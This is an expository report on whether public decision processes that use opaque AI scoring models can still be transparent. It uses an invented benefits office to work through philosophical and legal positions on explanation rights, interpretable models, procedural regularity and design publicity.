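# Transparent decision processes with opaque AI components

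## The question and its terms

Public bodies and employers increasingly use AI models trained on past cases in decisions about people. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) mentions benefits decisions and parking fines among the government services where this already happens. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people who rely on them, and sometimes the people who built them, cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Yet laws such as the European Union's AI Act require transparency. The question is whether a decision process that contains an opaque model can still be transparent.

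A decision process here means all the rules, data, models, people, records and appeals that lead from a case to a binding outcome. A component, such as a scoring model or a caseworker, is a part of that process that takes an input and passes on an output.

### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year. It settles 7,000 of them by its published rules alone, paying 5,500 and refusing 1,500. A model bought from an outside vendor scores the remaining 3,000 from 0 to 100, and nobody at the office can follow how it gets from the file to the score. The office pays the 2,400 claims that score under 70. The other 600 go to a caseworker, who pays 360 and refuses 240. She must give written reasons for every refusal without citing the score. Refused claimants can appeal to a tribunal, which never sees the score.

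| Route | Claims | Paid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules alone | 7,000 | 5,500 | 1,500 |
| Model, score under 70 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Model, score 70 or above, then caseworker | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Total before appeals | 10,000 | 8,260 | 1,740 |

Every refusal is based on a published rule or a caseworker's judgement, and none is made by the model. But each of the 240 people the caseworker refused would have received the money if their score had been 69.

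### Transparent to whom, about what, and for what purpose

How transparent this office is depends on who is looking and at which part of the process. A claimant excluded by the rules can look up the condition she failed. If a caseworker refuses her claim instead, she gets a letter with reasons, but she cannot find out why her claim went to a caseworker when 2,400 others did not. The tribunal can read the letter but learns nothing from it about the score. The vendor's engineer can inspect the model but may not know what a caseworker does with a claim that scores 74.

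*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) bases its definition of transparency on this kind of variation. It treats transparency as a relation between a system and a role. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that people in that role can get answers to their legitimate questions, meaning those they need settled to use their rights or meet their responsibilities. The paper distinguishes two kinds of access, neither of which makes up for a lack of the other: knowledge of how the process is built, which it compares to a manual in a drawer, and readings from actual cases, which it compares to a wall of live gauges.

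The researchers applied the definition to a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool, which interviews candidates by chat and ranks them. For each of five roles, they judged which questions people could answer before the tool was introduced and which they could answer under three ways of fitting it into the hiring process. They found both gains and losses in transparency. For example, the person who hears appeals could not check from the old records whether the hiring staff had followed the designed procedure, because the staff deliberated informally and kept little beyond personal notes and rough scores. If the tool's scores replaced the staff's own first scoring, this assessor could partly check it. But the assessor also needs to know whether a decision would have differed under the facts that an appellant raises. The assessor could partly determine this from the old records,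 but not at all from the new ones under the same arrangement. These are the researchers' judgements about one planned system, so they are little guide to how often such trade-offs occur. They do show that one change to a process can make it more transparent to a person in one respect and less transparent to the same person in another.

The definition deliberately leaves out whether people understand the answers they can get. David Heald, a scholar of public administration whose distinctions Murray-Rust and colleagues take up, addresses this by distinguishing nominal from effective transparency. If the benefits office put the vendor's source code on its website, the transparency would be nominal, because most claimants couldn't use the code. Heald also separates transparency about events from transparency about the processes that produce them. He further distinguishes upward transparency,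 which lets superiors observe subordinates, as when a manager reads the caseworker's files, from downward transparency, which lets the people subject to decisions observe those who make them. An office can have plenty of upward transparency and almost no downward transparency.

People also want transparency for different purposes. The practitioners interviewed for *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), who worked on machine learning in the public sector, wanted it to build trust inside their organisations and help staff make better decisions. They also wanted some opacity, to stop people gaming the system. What claimants need to see depends on the right they are exercising. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that people need to see errors to have them corrected, and need to see which factors counted to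 exercise a right against discrimination. A citizen who will never claim a benefit may still want what the philosopher Seth Lazar calls publicity, which requires that people subject to power be able to tell whether it is used legitimately. Disclosure may serve none of these purposes. Ananny and Crawford warn in *Seeing without knowing* against equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

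### Four questions about one office

The question "is it transparent?" is more useful when split into four smaller ones: what the rules are, who did what, how cases come out overall, and why a particular case came out as it did. These are similar to the four kinds of access that Brännström and colleagues found people needed in the recruitment case: access to the structure of the process, to what happened in a specific case, to records of past cases, and to patterns across many cases.

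The office decides 7,000 of the 10,000 claims entirely by its published rules. For the other 3,000, it can also publish the routing rule, which is to pay claims that score under 70 and send the rest to a caseworker. But it cannot publish a rule for getting from a claimant's file to a score, because nobody there knows one.

Establishing *who did what* requires records, but no insight into the model. The office can log which rule applied, what the score was, which version of the model produced it and which caseworker signed the letter. Even these records can easily be incomplete. The recruitment tool's vendor sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators instead of the automatic scoring, but the score sheets given to the recruiter did not indicate this. A recruiter could therefore mistake a person's judgement for a machine's, which one extra field on the form would have prevented.

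*How do cases come out overall?* The office refuses 17.4 per cent of all claims, 8 per cent of those the model scores and 40 per cent of those the caseworker sees. It could break these figures down by district or age without looking inside the model. The figures do not show how many of the 2,400 claims paid on the score alone should have been refused, or how many of the 240 refused claims should have been paid. To find out, somebody has to check a sample of the files.

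*Why did this case come out as it did?* For the 1,500 claims that the rules exclude, the office can name the condition that excluded them. For the 240 that the caseworker refused, it has to explain both why she refused the claim and why the claim reached her. The letter contains her stated reasons, meaning the explanation attached to the decision, which may or may not be what settled it. The claim reached her because it scored 70 or above, but the office cannot say why it scored 74 rather than 66.

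Process transparency means that an audience can know the rules, roles, records and results of the whole procedure. Component transparency means that an audience can follow how one component turns its input into its output. With good records and honest statistics, the office could offer a great deal of process transparency but no component transparency for its model.

### What makes a component opaque

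A component is opaque to a given audience if that audience cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine "thinks"*, traced the opacity of machine learning to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and complexity at scale. The benefits office could face all three at once. The vendor may hide the model to protect its business. If it handed over the code, the caseworker could not read it. Even an expert who can read the code may not understand how the model reaches its results, because it weighs a great many variables at once instead of working in steps that a person can follow. The source of opacity matters because a contract clause or a court order can end secrecy, and an expert can make up for a layperson's lack of skill, but none of these removes complexity.

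*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that Burrell does not define opacity itself. The opacity she attributes to complexity at scale is a variant of an older idea of the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Its standard statement is in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque to that agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore always relative to an agent. The vendor's secrecy makes the model opaque to the tribunal now, but a disclosure order might partly change that. If the model is complex enough, it is essentially opaque to every human being, including the vendor's engineers.

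The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is the weak part of this definition. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) raises a dilemma about computer simulations that also applies to the benefits model. If the elements are large (the file goes in, the score comes out), there are few of them and a person can know them, so the process does not count as opaque. If they are tiny, down to single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so again the process may not count as opaque. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek instead define a process as opaque when nobody can check all the steps of its justification by hand. Beisbart finds this clearer but too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. His definition is more practical for an office full of laypeople because it treats opacity as a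 matter of degree and focuses on understanding.

Humphreys also defined the opposite of opacity. In his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), which Greif quotes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, a process is transparent if an agent can break what happens between input and output into modular steps, each methodologically acceptable both alone and in combination with the others. He had computer models in mind, but the definition can also be applied to the benefits office, where the steps are to apply the published rules, score the remaining cases, compare each score with 70, have a caseworker examine the high scorers, and hear appeals. Whether this process is transparent then depends on what makes the scoring step acceptable. Must someone be able to follow how the score is produced, or is a good record of tested performance enough? Humphreys observes that philosophers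 have long asked the same about scientific instruments, where it is unsettled whether users must know what happens between input and output to know that the reading is accurate.

The words "in combination" also matter. Greif argues that each computational element of a model may be clear while the model as a whole stays opaque, because the elements interact in too many ways. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) draws finer distinctions in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, and her objection to Humphreys starts from the same problem. Creel says that, in a bare sense, anyone can break any program into steps, since a computer leaves a path that a person can trace. But tracing a long program could take longer than a human life, and the person might still not know how the steps jointly produce the result.

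Creel therefore separates three levels at which a computational system can be transparent. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and input data. Any of them can be present without the others. A person who has the input and weights of a small neural network can trace every unit's response and predict the result, but still not know why the network classifies as it does. Machine learning also involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. The vendor could explain to the benefits office exactly how it trained the model without anyone learning what rule the model applies to claims.

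Run transparency comes closest to what a refused claimant needs first. Suppose the office's database holds an out-of-date address for her, and the error pushed her score over 70. Inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal the error, but the record of that day's inputs might. Creel's example is the risk score that courts use to predict reoffending. If the score draws on arrest records, and the police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, the fault is in the data and cannot be found by reading the code. Creel deliberately excludes secrecy and lack of skill, so her three levels subdivide only the opacity that remains for competent people with full access. In the benefits office the other obstacles come first, because the claimant cannot ask about the run until someone admits that there was a score.

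### Three positions

This report refers to three positions on the main question. The component view holds that a process is no more transparent than the parts that determine its outcome. The procedure view holds that transparency is a property of the whole procedure, which can be transparent even if one part is opaque. In one version of this view, design publicity, institutions should make public what a model is for and how well it serves that purpose. The substitution view holds that reliability or justification can serve the purposes for which people want transparency, so an office that can show its scores are sound may not owe anyone an explanation of how they are produced. Defenders of these views disagree about whether human judgement, which nobody can inspect directly either, sets a precedent for relying on opaque models. They also disagree about how much anyone can learn about a process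 without looking inside the model, and about whether the reasons in a letter like the caseworker's are the ones that decided the case.

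## The view that a process is only as transparent as its parts

Suppose the caseworker at the benefits office has refused a claim that scored 74, and nobody can tell the claimant why it scored so high. On the component view, no amount of openness elsewhere makes up for this. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. A decision is transparent to an audience only if that audience can know the grounds that settled it.
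2. Where a model settles the outcome, the grounds lie in how the model gets from input to output.
3. The audience cannot follow how the model does this.
4. So the decision is not transparent to that audience, however open the rest of the process is.

Extending this argument to the whole process requires one more assumption, that a process is no more transparent than the decisions it produces.

The philosophers whose work best supports this argument accept only part of it. Most defend premise 1 in arguing for a right to an explanation or a duty to give one, and they disagree about who the audience is and what counts as a ground. Some think a process that includes an opaque model can pass their test.

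### Why people must be able to know the grounds

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues for premise 1 from the nature of power. He defines power as the ability of some people to shape others' prospects, options and attitudes when those others cannot do the same in return. The benefits office has this power over its claimants even when it decides well. Lazar holds that officials must not only decide well but also keep within set limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, answer challenges, and hold their power by authorisation from the people subject to it. He derives the publicity requirement from these conditions, because those people must be able to tell whether officials meet them.

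Lazar argues that officials cannot meet the conditions in secret. He imagines a town that picks 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Nobody can establish that the constable has any authority, so Lazar doubts that the order gives the passer-by a reason to obey, and he concludes that the town has failed to confer authority at all. He similarly claims that people who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals do not enjoy equal standing. This claim is easier to dispute, since one could reply that a claimant whom the office secretly treats fairly lacks only the assurance of fair treatment. Lazar answers that social relations consist partly in how the people in them understand those relations.

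Lazar turns the requirement into a list of things that institutions using AI must explain. The table compares the main items with what the benefits office could offer while nobody can understand how its model works.

| What people must be able to check | What Lazar wants explained | What the office could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which rules the system applies, and how its designers adapted them | The routing rule, but no rule for getting from file to score |
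| Evidence | The data that trained the model | A full answer, if the vendor discloses the data |
| Equal treatment | Whether changing an irrelevant feature, such as race, changes the result | Test results from pairs of made-up claims |
| Robustness | Whether a small change in the input, or an equally good model, would have reversed the result | Tests of small changes; only the vendor could supply other models |
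| Right reasons | Whether the features that drive the result matter to the decision | At best an approximation |
| Responsibility and authority | Who made the system work as it does, and who authorised them | Records and contracts |

The office can provide much of what is on this list, but it cannot state the rule inside the model or show whether the score responds to features that matter. Lazar thinks an institution can still satisfy publicity by explaining its decision systems instead of each decision, and that it owes explanations mainly to the political community. Where disclosure would let people game a system, the institution can explain it to their representatives.

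So Lazar supports premise 1 without accepting the conclusion. He comes closest to the component view when he writes about self-determination. He compares a person who follows a horoscope, and happens to do well, with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The first person is less self-determining, and Lazar thinks a community that decides through models nobody understands loses something similar.

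Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most people would prefer a more effective treatment to one their doctor can explain. He replies that medicine is a favourable case, because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. That last condition may not hold for an office that saves money on every refusal.

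### What a claimant could do with an explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the interests of the people a decision affects. One of her examples is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. used to rate its teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh argues that such people lack the means for what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and contesting mistakes. She thinks people's interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to justify a right to explanation in any hierarchical institution they cannot realistically avoid.

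Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of a mistake is not as useful as an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test in the applications. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with the same evidence unless they also knew why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job. Similarly, telling the refused claimant that she scored 74 would not give her a ground of appeal.

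Vredenburgh nonetheless asks for much less than component transparency. Institutions must give the relevant rules in general terms, with the reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use them. They may keep using a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that roughly match it. She cites an Australian system that sent mistaken debt notices to people on benefits because it assumed they earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular work could correct the errors without knowing how the system had handled their own files. The example supports general explanations, but it is an easy case because the faulty rule can be stated in one sentence, which the benefits office cannot do for its model.

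Where the stakes are high and the decision distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh's right rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to conform to the rules. A payment that the law grants to everyone who qualifies looks like an entitlement. Whether the right rules out the benefits office's procedure then depends on what the score is for. The office might answer that claimants have to satisfy the rules of the benefit, not the model, and that a high score only brings a second look. But the caseworker refuses 40 per cent of the claims given a second look, while the office pays all the claims that the model doesn't flag, so a claimant has good reason to want to know what separates the two groups.

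Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they grant that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, according to a summary by the research group MINT (2025). To help anyone plan or appeal, an explanation must be true and open to checking. But if the criteria are learned from data instead of written in a rulebook, a decision-maker may have to give up some accuracy to provide such explanations.

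Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, isolates the planning part of the interest by imagining a system with no other fault. GOV-1 selects candidates for government jobs from a questionnaire, and no team of people or rival system does it better. Rejected applicants can have their applications considered by other means, the government answers for mistakes, and people trust the results. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for high grades or a place on an exchange programme. Vaassen concludes that even a reliable and fair system can harm people's autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives by their own goals.

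This is the best argument for premise 1 against anyone who thinks reliability can substitute for transparency, because the example assumes the system is reliable and the complaint still holds. It applies less strongly to the benefits office, because students spend years preparing for a career, whereas few people arrange their lives to get a low score on a benefits claim.

Vaassen's account of opacity also weakens a later step in the argument. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On the account of causal explanation he adopts, the poor references explain a rejection if changing them alone would change the applicant's chances. Someone can know this without knowing how the model encodes references. Researchers can look for such patterns by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs, so the office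 might learn that a mismatched address raises scores without anyone tracing the calculation. Vaassen concedes that researchers using these methods can mistake a correlation for a cause, and he leaves open whether the methods are reliable enough in any given use. If they are, a claimant could learn what she needs even if premise 3 is true.

### Reasons about a person and patterns about people like her

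According to premise 2, the grounds of the decision lie inside the model. The best support for this premise is an argument that political theorists make about democratic legitimacy. Officials apply laws that others have made, so their decisions are legitimate only if they rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and only if the people affected can find out those reasons. A model trained on past cases instead scores a claim by its statistical similarity to earlier claims. If the claimant scored 74 because her file resembles files that the office used to refuse, the score reflects a pattern among other people, and she cannot even find out what the pattern is.

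If this argument is right, the problem is both what the model does and the office's silence about it. But the argument proves less about the 240 refusals than about the scores, because the caseworker has to find her reasons in the file. Theorists can also accept the argument and still allow opaque models, provided the institution publicly justifies introducing them and appeals do not depend on them. The invented office meets the second condition, since the tribunal decides appeals without the score.

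The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that the complaint rests on a duty to give people's cases proper consideration, rather than on a duty to disclose. If they are right, publishing the model would not help a claimant whose circumstances the office had never properly weighed. It would still matter whether anyone could understand the model, because an office that does not know what affected the score can hardly show that it considered the right things.

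### Choosing a model that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions, whereas all of the arguments above take the opaque model as given. Developers would restrict a model's form so that people can see how it uses its variables. Rudin accepts premise 3 for black boxes and denies that a second model built to explain them can make up for their opacity. If the explanation always matched the black box, it could replace the black box. Since it does not, it is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the benefits model 90 per cent of the time would misdescribe about 60 of the 600 scores of 70 or above, if its errors were evenly spread, and the claimants would not know which ones. Even where the explanation and the model agree, they may use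 different features.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. She compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate.

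The three rules look like something a person made up, but an algorithm found them. It searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

The comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than it first appears. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and Rudin says that it did not come from machine learning and would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. She also made the wider claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, and that complex and simpler models often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the variables meaningful. In her work on New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and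 the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

Later work suggested why this might be common. On many datasets, many different models perform almost equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls these the Rashomon set and gives conditions under which a large set must contain a simpler model that is also accurate. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise in the data. Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) combines these results to argue that the trade-off goes away when the data is noisy enough and a simple class of models can represent the complex ones well. Benefits claims may well be noisy enough, but the theory cannot establish whether a particular office's files are.

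Evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mixed, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the black box would order about 17 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The paper treats this as a real loss for the interpretable model and as evidence against Rudin's view, though not conclusive evidence. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which combinations of many models did best and interpretable models lost only a little. It also describes a study of policy problems that found no direct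 trade-off, but also no inherent advantage in explainability for interpretable models.

Newer designs may narrow the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network meant to be interpretable. It beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset its developers tried and matched their baseline black boxes on two. But an office still could not know in advance which interpretable model would work best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, and no black boxes, on 216 datasets. For classification, they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

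Rudin seems to have been right that interpretable models need not be much less accurate, at least for data in tables. But a small loss of accuracy is common enough that an office would have to measure it on its own claims. Her milder policy proposal would lead to such measurements, since it would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Her stronger proposal would forbid the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. We can't infer much from the theory or these measurements about models that process letters or medical reports.

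### The argument applied to one refusal

Together, the score of 74 and the caseworker's judgement cost the claimant her benefit, but her letter covers only the judgement.

The component argument holds for the question "why was I flagged?" The score alone determined where her claim went, and the reasons for the score lie in a model that nobody at the office can follow. If an out-of-date address pushed her score over 70, she could contest every sentence of the letter without addressing the error. She can learn from the published routing rule that 70 was the threshold, but not what she would have had to change to fall below it.

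The argument is much weaker on the other three questions, which concern the rules, who did what, and how cases come out overall. It does identify one missing rule, the one for getting from a file to a score. To answer the rest, the office needs honest records and some money for checking files, and a model that everyone could understand would provide neither.

The argument fits best with the 2,400 claims that the office pays, since those are the only ones it decides on the score alone. This is odd, because none of those claimants has a reason to complain. Taxpayers might, if the model lets through claims that the office should refuse. Their complaint is easier to make sense of on Lazar's view, where the office owes its explanation to the public, than on Vredenburgh's or Vaassen's, where it owes one to the person affected.

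### Which premise an opponent must deny

Premise 3, that the audience cannot follow the model, is hard to dispute in this office. Rudin's remedy is to replace the model with one the audience can follow. This would make the premise false, but it is not an objection to the argument.

Defenders of the substitution view have to reject premise 1 or argue that it does little damage to their view. They can say that a decision is transparent enough once people know that its method is sound. More plausibly, they can admit that the decision is not transparent but deny that this leaves anyone worse off. They then have to answer the example of GOV-1, whose applicants have every assurance of reliability and still cannot plan.

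Defenders of the procedure view can deny premise 2. They would say that the office's reasons for sending the claim to a caseworker were its public rule about scores and its evidence that high-scoring claims need checking, and that the model's calculation is only the means of applying the rule. This is a reasonable answer to a citizen who asks why the office uses a model at all, but a poor one for the claimant with the wrong address, who already knows the rule and wants to know why her claim scored high.

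They could instead accept all of the numbered argument and reject the added assumption that a process is no more transparent than its decisions. The scoring of this claim would then be opaque, but the procedure around it could still be transparent. This position is easier to hold because it does not require pretending that the claimant has had an answer. However, its defenders must show what someone gains from an open procedure that leaves their own case partly unexplained.

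## The view that transparency belongs to the procedure

A claimant who cannot find out why she scored 74 may still want to know whether the office scored everyone with the same model, or whether somebody moved the threshold with her in mind. The office can answer both questions even though nobody there understands the model. Defenders of the procedure view think most of what people want from transparency is information of this kind. On their view, the power over claimants lies with the people who bought the model, set the threshold at 70 and decided what happens to high scorers. The office can publish their reasons for these choices, and others can criticise them. Nobody chose the individual steps of the model's calculation, so following them would reveal little about how the office uses its power.

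### The same rule for everyone

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that, in most settings, an automated procedure should offer at least procedural regularity. This means people know that the same procedure applied to them as to everyone else, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage them in particular. The idea comes from American constitutional law, which requires general rules instead of rules made for individual cases. An authority can break this requirement without naming anyone. For example, a tax office's risk model might single out a particular taxpayer by giving extra weight to people of one gender who were born in one month and live in one postal area.

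Kroll and colleagues list four things that the designers of a computer system can guarantee:

- The authority used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases the rule would decide.
- A reviewer who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

People can check these guarantees without understanding the rule. Cryptographic methods can even keep the rule secret while proving that an authority applied it consistently.

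Even when a rule is published, people may wonder whether officials used it in their case. The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the lottery the United States uses to award some of its visas. Suppose a program gives each entrant a random number and the lowest numbers win. Anyone can understand this program, but an official could rerun it until a friend won, and nobody could tell from the code. The process can't be checked even though every component is clear. The example shows that Rudin's remedy, choosing a model that people can follow, would not be enough to make a process transparent. It does not refute the component view, which holds only that a process is *no more* transparent than its parts.

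### Why an opaque model does not excuse its owner

Kroll's solo paper a year later, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), rejects the idea that some systems are too hard to understand to be governed. He calls this a category error because it blames the machine for something its designers and users are responsible for. People build and buy systems for a purpose, so somebody must have decided that the benefits office's model was good enough for the job before the office started using it. Outsiders can ask for that person's grounds, and Kroll would call a decision made on inadequate grounds malpractice.

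He describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. One is to examine its design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know the finished system does what they wanted. Developers in safety-critical industries already document such evidence to convince sceptical experts. The other is to measure the system's inputs, its outputs and their effects on people.

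Reviewing a model and measuring its results can both expose a bad one. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to be good borrowers, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a proper review should reject the model. When ProPublica measured the results of COMPAS, a secret score that predicts reoffending, it found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. An explanation of one defendant's score would not have revealed this disparity, which is one reason Kroll thinks an individual right to explanation is the wrong remedy. Another is that a system can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and people tend to believe a machine's answers.

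Kroll's argument works against an office that says nobody can blame it because nobody understands its model. It doesn't help the refused claimant, because the office could have excellent reasons for buying the model and still nobody would know why it gave her a 74. Kroll also concedes that information about a system's design seldom reaches the people who need it for a review, and that authorities sometimes fail to act on good evidence. He blames this on the distribution of power instead of the technology, but that explanation doesn't help a claimant who has no records and no regulator on her side.

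### What an institution should publish about its model

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) sets out what the public would need to know to judge whether decisions made with an algorithm are justified. Its example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the entrance to prevent terrorist attacks.

The first requirement, value transparency, is to state the system's goals and why they are worth pursuing. At the stadium, the system's main goal is to prevent an attack, but the owners would probably also want it to be reliable, fair and not too disruptive. The designers and the people who deploy the system should share these goals. Otherwise the system does not serve the reasons of the people who are supposed to control it.

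Someone must turn a goal into something measurable before a computer can be programmed to achieve it, and translation transparency means disclosing how they did so. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose could count a customer as lost if she brought in no revenue for a year. Or it could also require that she took no flights, so that people travelling on free tickets would not count as lost. In the stadium example, the vendor discloses that it treats admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, and therefore trains the system to classify as many people correctly as possible. It defines fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups. The disclosure makes it easy to see that a system could meet the accuracy goal without stopping any terrorists. If one visitor in 50,000 were a terrorist, a system that let everyone in would be right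 99.998 per cent of the time.

Performance transparency covers how well the system meets its goals and how the vendor determined this. The vendor would publish the error rates for each group, describe the training pictures, and disclose whether it tested the system in the setting where it is used or in a different one. Consistency transparency, which is close to procedural regularity, means proving that the operator applies the same rules to everyone, even if nobody can observe those rules.

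Loi and colleagues contrast this with explanations of which features would have changed a person's result. Such explanations assume that the institution should judge people by those features. They can also mislead. A model that never uses race may still discriminate through postcodes, and then no explanation will mention race. A lender may also use race to make its errors equally common across groups, and an applicant who learns only that her race changed the result will probably think the lender discriminated against her.

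### Design publicity in the benefits office

The benefits office could meet all four requirements without understanding its model, provided the vendor cooperates.

| Requirement | What the office would publish | What people could then dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Why it uses a model, such as to find doubtful claims without delaying sound ones | Whether saving money is the real goal |
| Translation | What the vendor trained the model to predict, and why the threshold is 70 | Whether the prediction is a good stand-in for the goal |
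| Performance | Error rates from checked files on both sides of the threshold | Whether 240 refusals are worth 360 delayed payments |
| Consistency | Which version of the model scored each claim, with proof | Whether anyone got special treatment |

The translation would probably cause the most argument. If the vendor trained the model on past refusals, it predicts what caseworkers used to do, not who qualifies. People could object to that choice of training data without knowing how the model weighs its inputs.

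The performance figures would take the most work. The caseworker's refusal rate is poor evidence that the model finds the right claims, because she knows that every claim on her desk got a high score. The office could run a better test by adding some unmarked low-scoring claims to her pile and comparing how often she refuses each kind.

### Whether a sound procedure justifies its mistakes

Even a well-tested model will make mistakes. The information that would prevent them may not exist, or may be too expensive or too private to collect, and some predictions are about choices people have not yet made. A lender will therefore refuse some people who would have repaid. Loi and colleagues argue that such a refusal can still be just. They adapt their argument from the political philosopher John Rawls, who rejected judging a society's distribution of goods by comparing it with an ideal pattern.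 On his view, people's shares are just if they result from just institutions that officials apply impartially. Loi and colleagues treat the algorithm as an institution and its design goals as its principles of justice. If tests show that the algorithm meets justified goals, and the operator applies it consistently, then every decision it produces is procedurally just, including the mistaken ones.

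Defenders of this view have a reply to people who accept the system but want an exception for themselves. They imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving resources by lottery, until the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives him the resources. Such an arbitrary exception fails to treat the other patients with equal respect. But if the hospital made an exception for everyone who wanted one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose.

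The argument works for a lottery among patients who all have an equal claim. It works less well for benefits, because the law defines who qualifies, and a claimant who qualifies has a right to the money whatever the outcome of the procedure. Rawls himself distinguished a fair gamble, whose result is just whatever it turns out to be, from a criminal trial, which can convict an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules. He considered such a conviction unjust. Refusing someone who qualifies for a benefit is more like the wrongful conviction, because the office still owes her the money even if it is not to blame for the error.

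The argument is more convincing for the routing, because nobody has a right to avoid a second check. The office can reasonably impose a short delay on the 360 people whom the caseworker paid, if it can show that the checks are worthwhile.

### From the model to the whole office

Design publicity is still mostly about the model. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They want people to look across a system instead of inside it, at how its people and machines affect one another. In the benefits office, this would mean examining the vendor's contract, the caseworker's workload and the papers that reach the tribunal. But Ananny and Crawford also warn that disclosure may achieve nothing if nobody has the power to act on it, and that it burdens individuals with finding and interpreting information. Both warnings are problems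 for the procedure view too, because they apply to a published procedure as much as to published code.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh propose the more practical standard that people should be able to review each stage of the process. The invented office fails this standard at the appeal, because the tribunal never sees the score. The office could fix this by adding the score and the file's inputs to the appeal papers.

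Records alone do not justify anything, however. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish letting people see what an authority does and keeps on file from giving them adequate reasons for its actions. The office could open every file without having a good reason for choosing 70 as the threshold, or give a good reason while keeping the model closed. The procedure view depends mainly on reasons, but people need some access to the files to check that the reasons are true.

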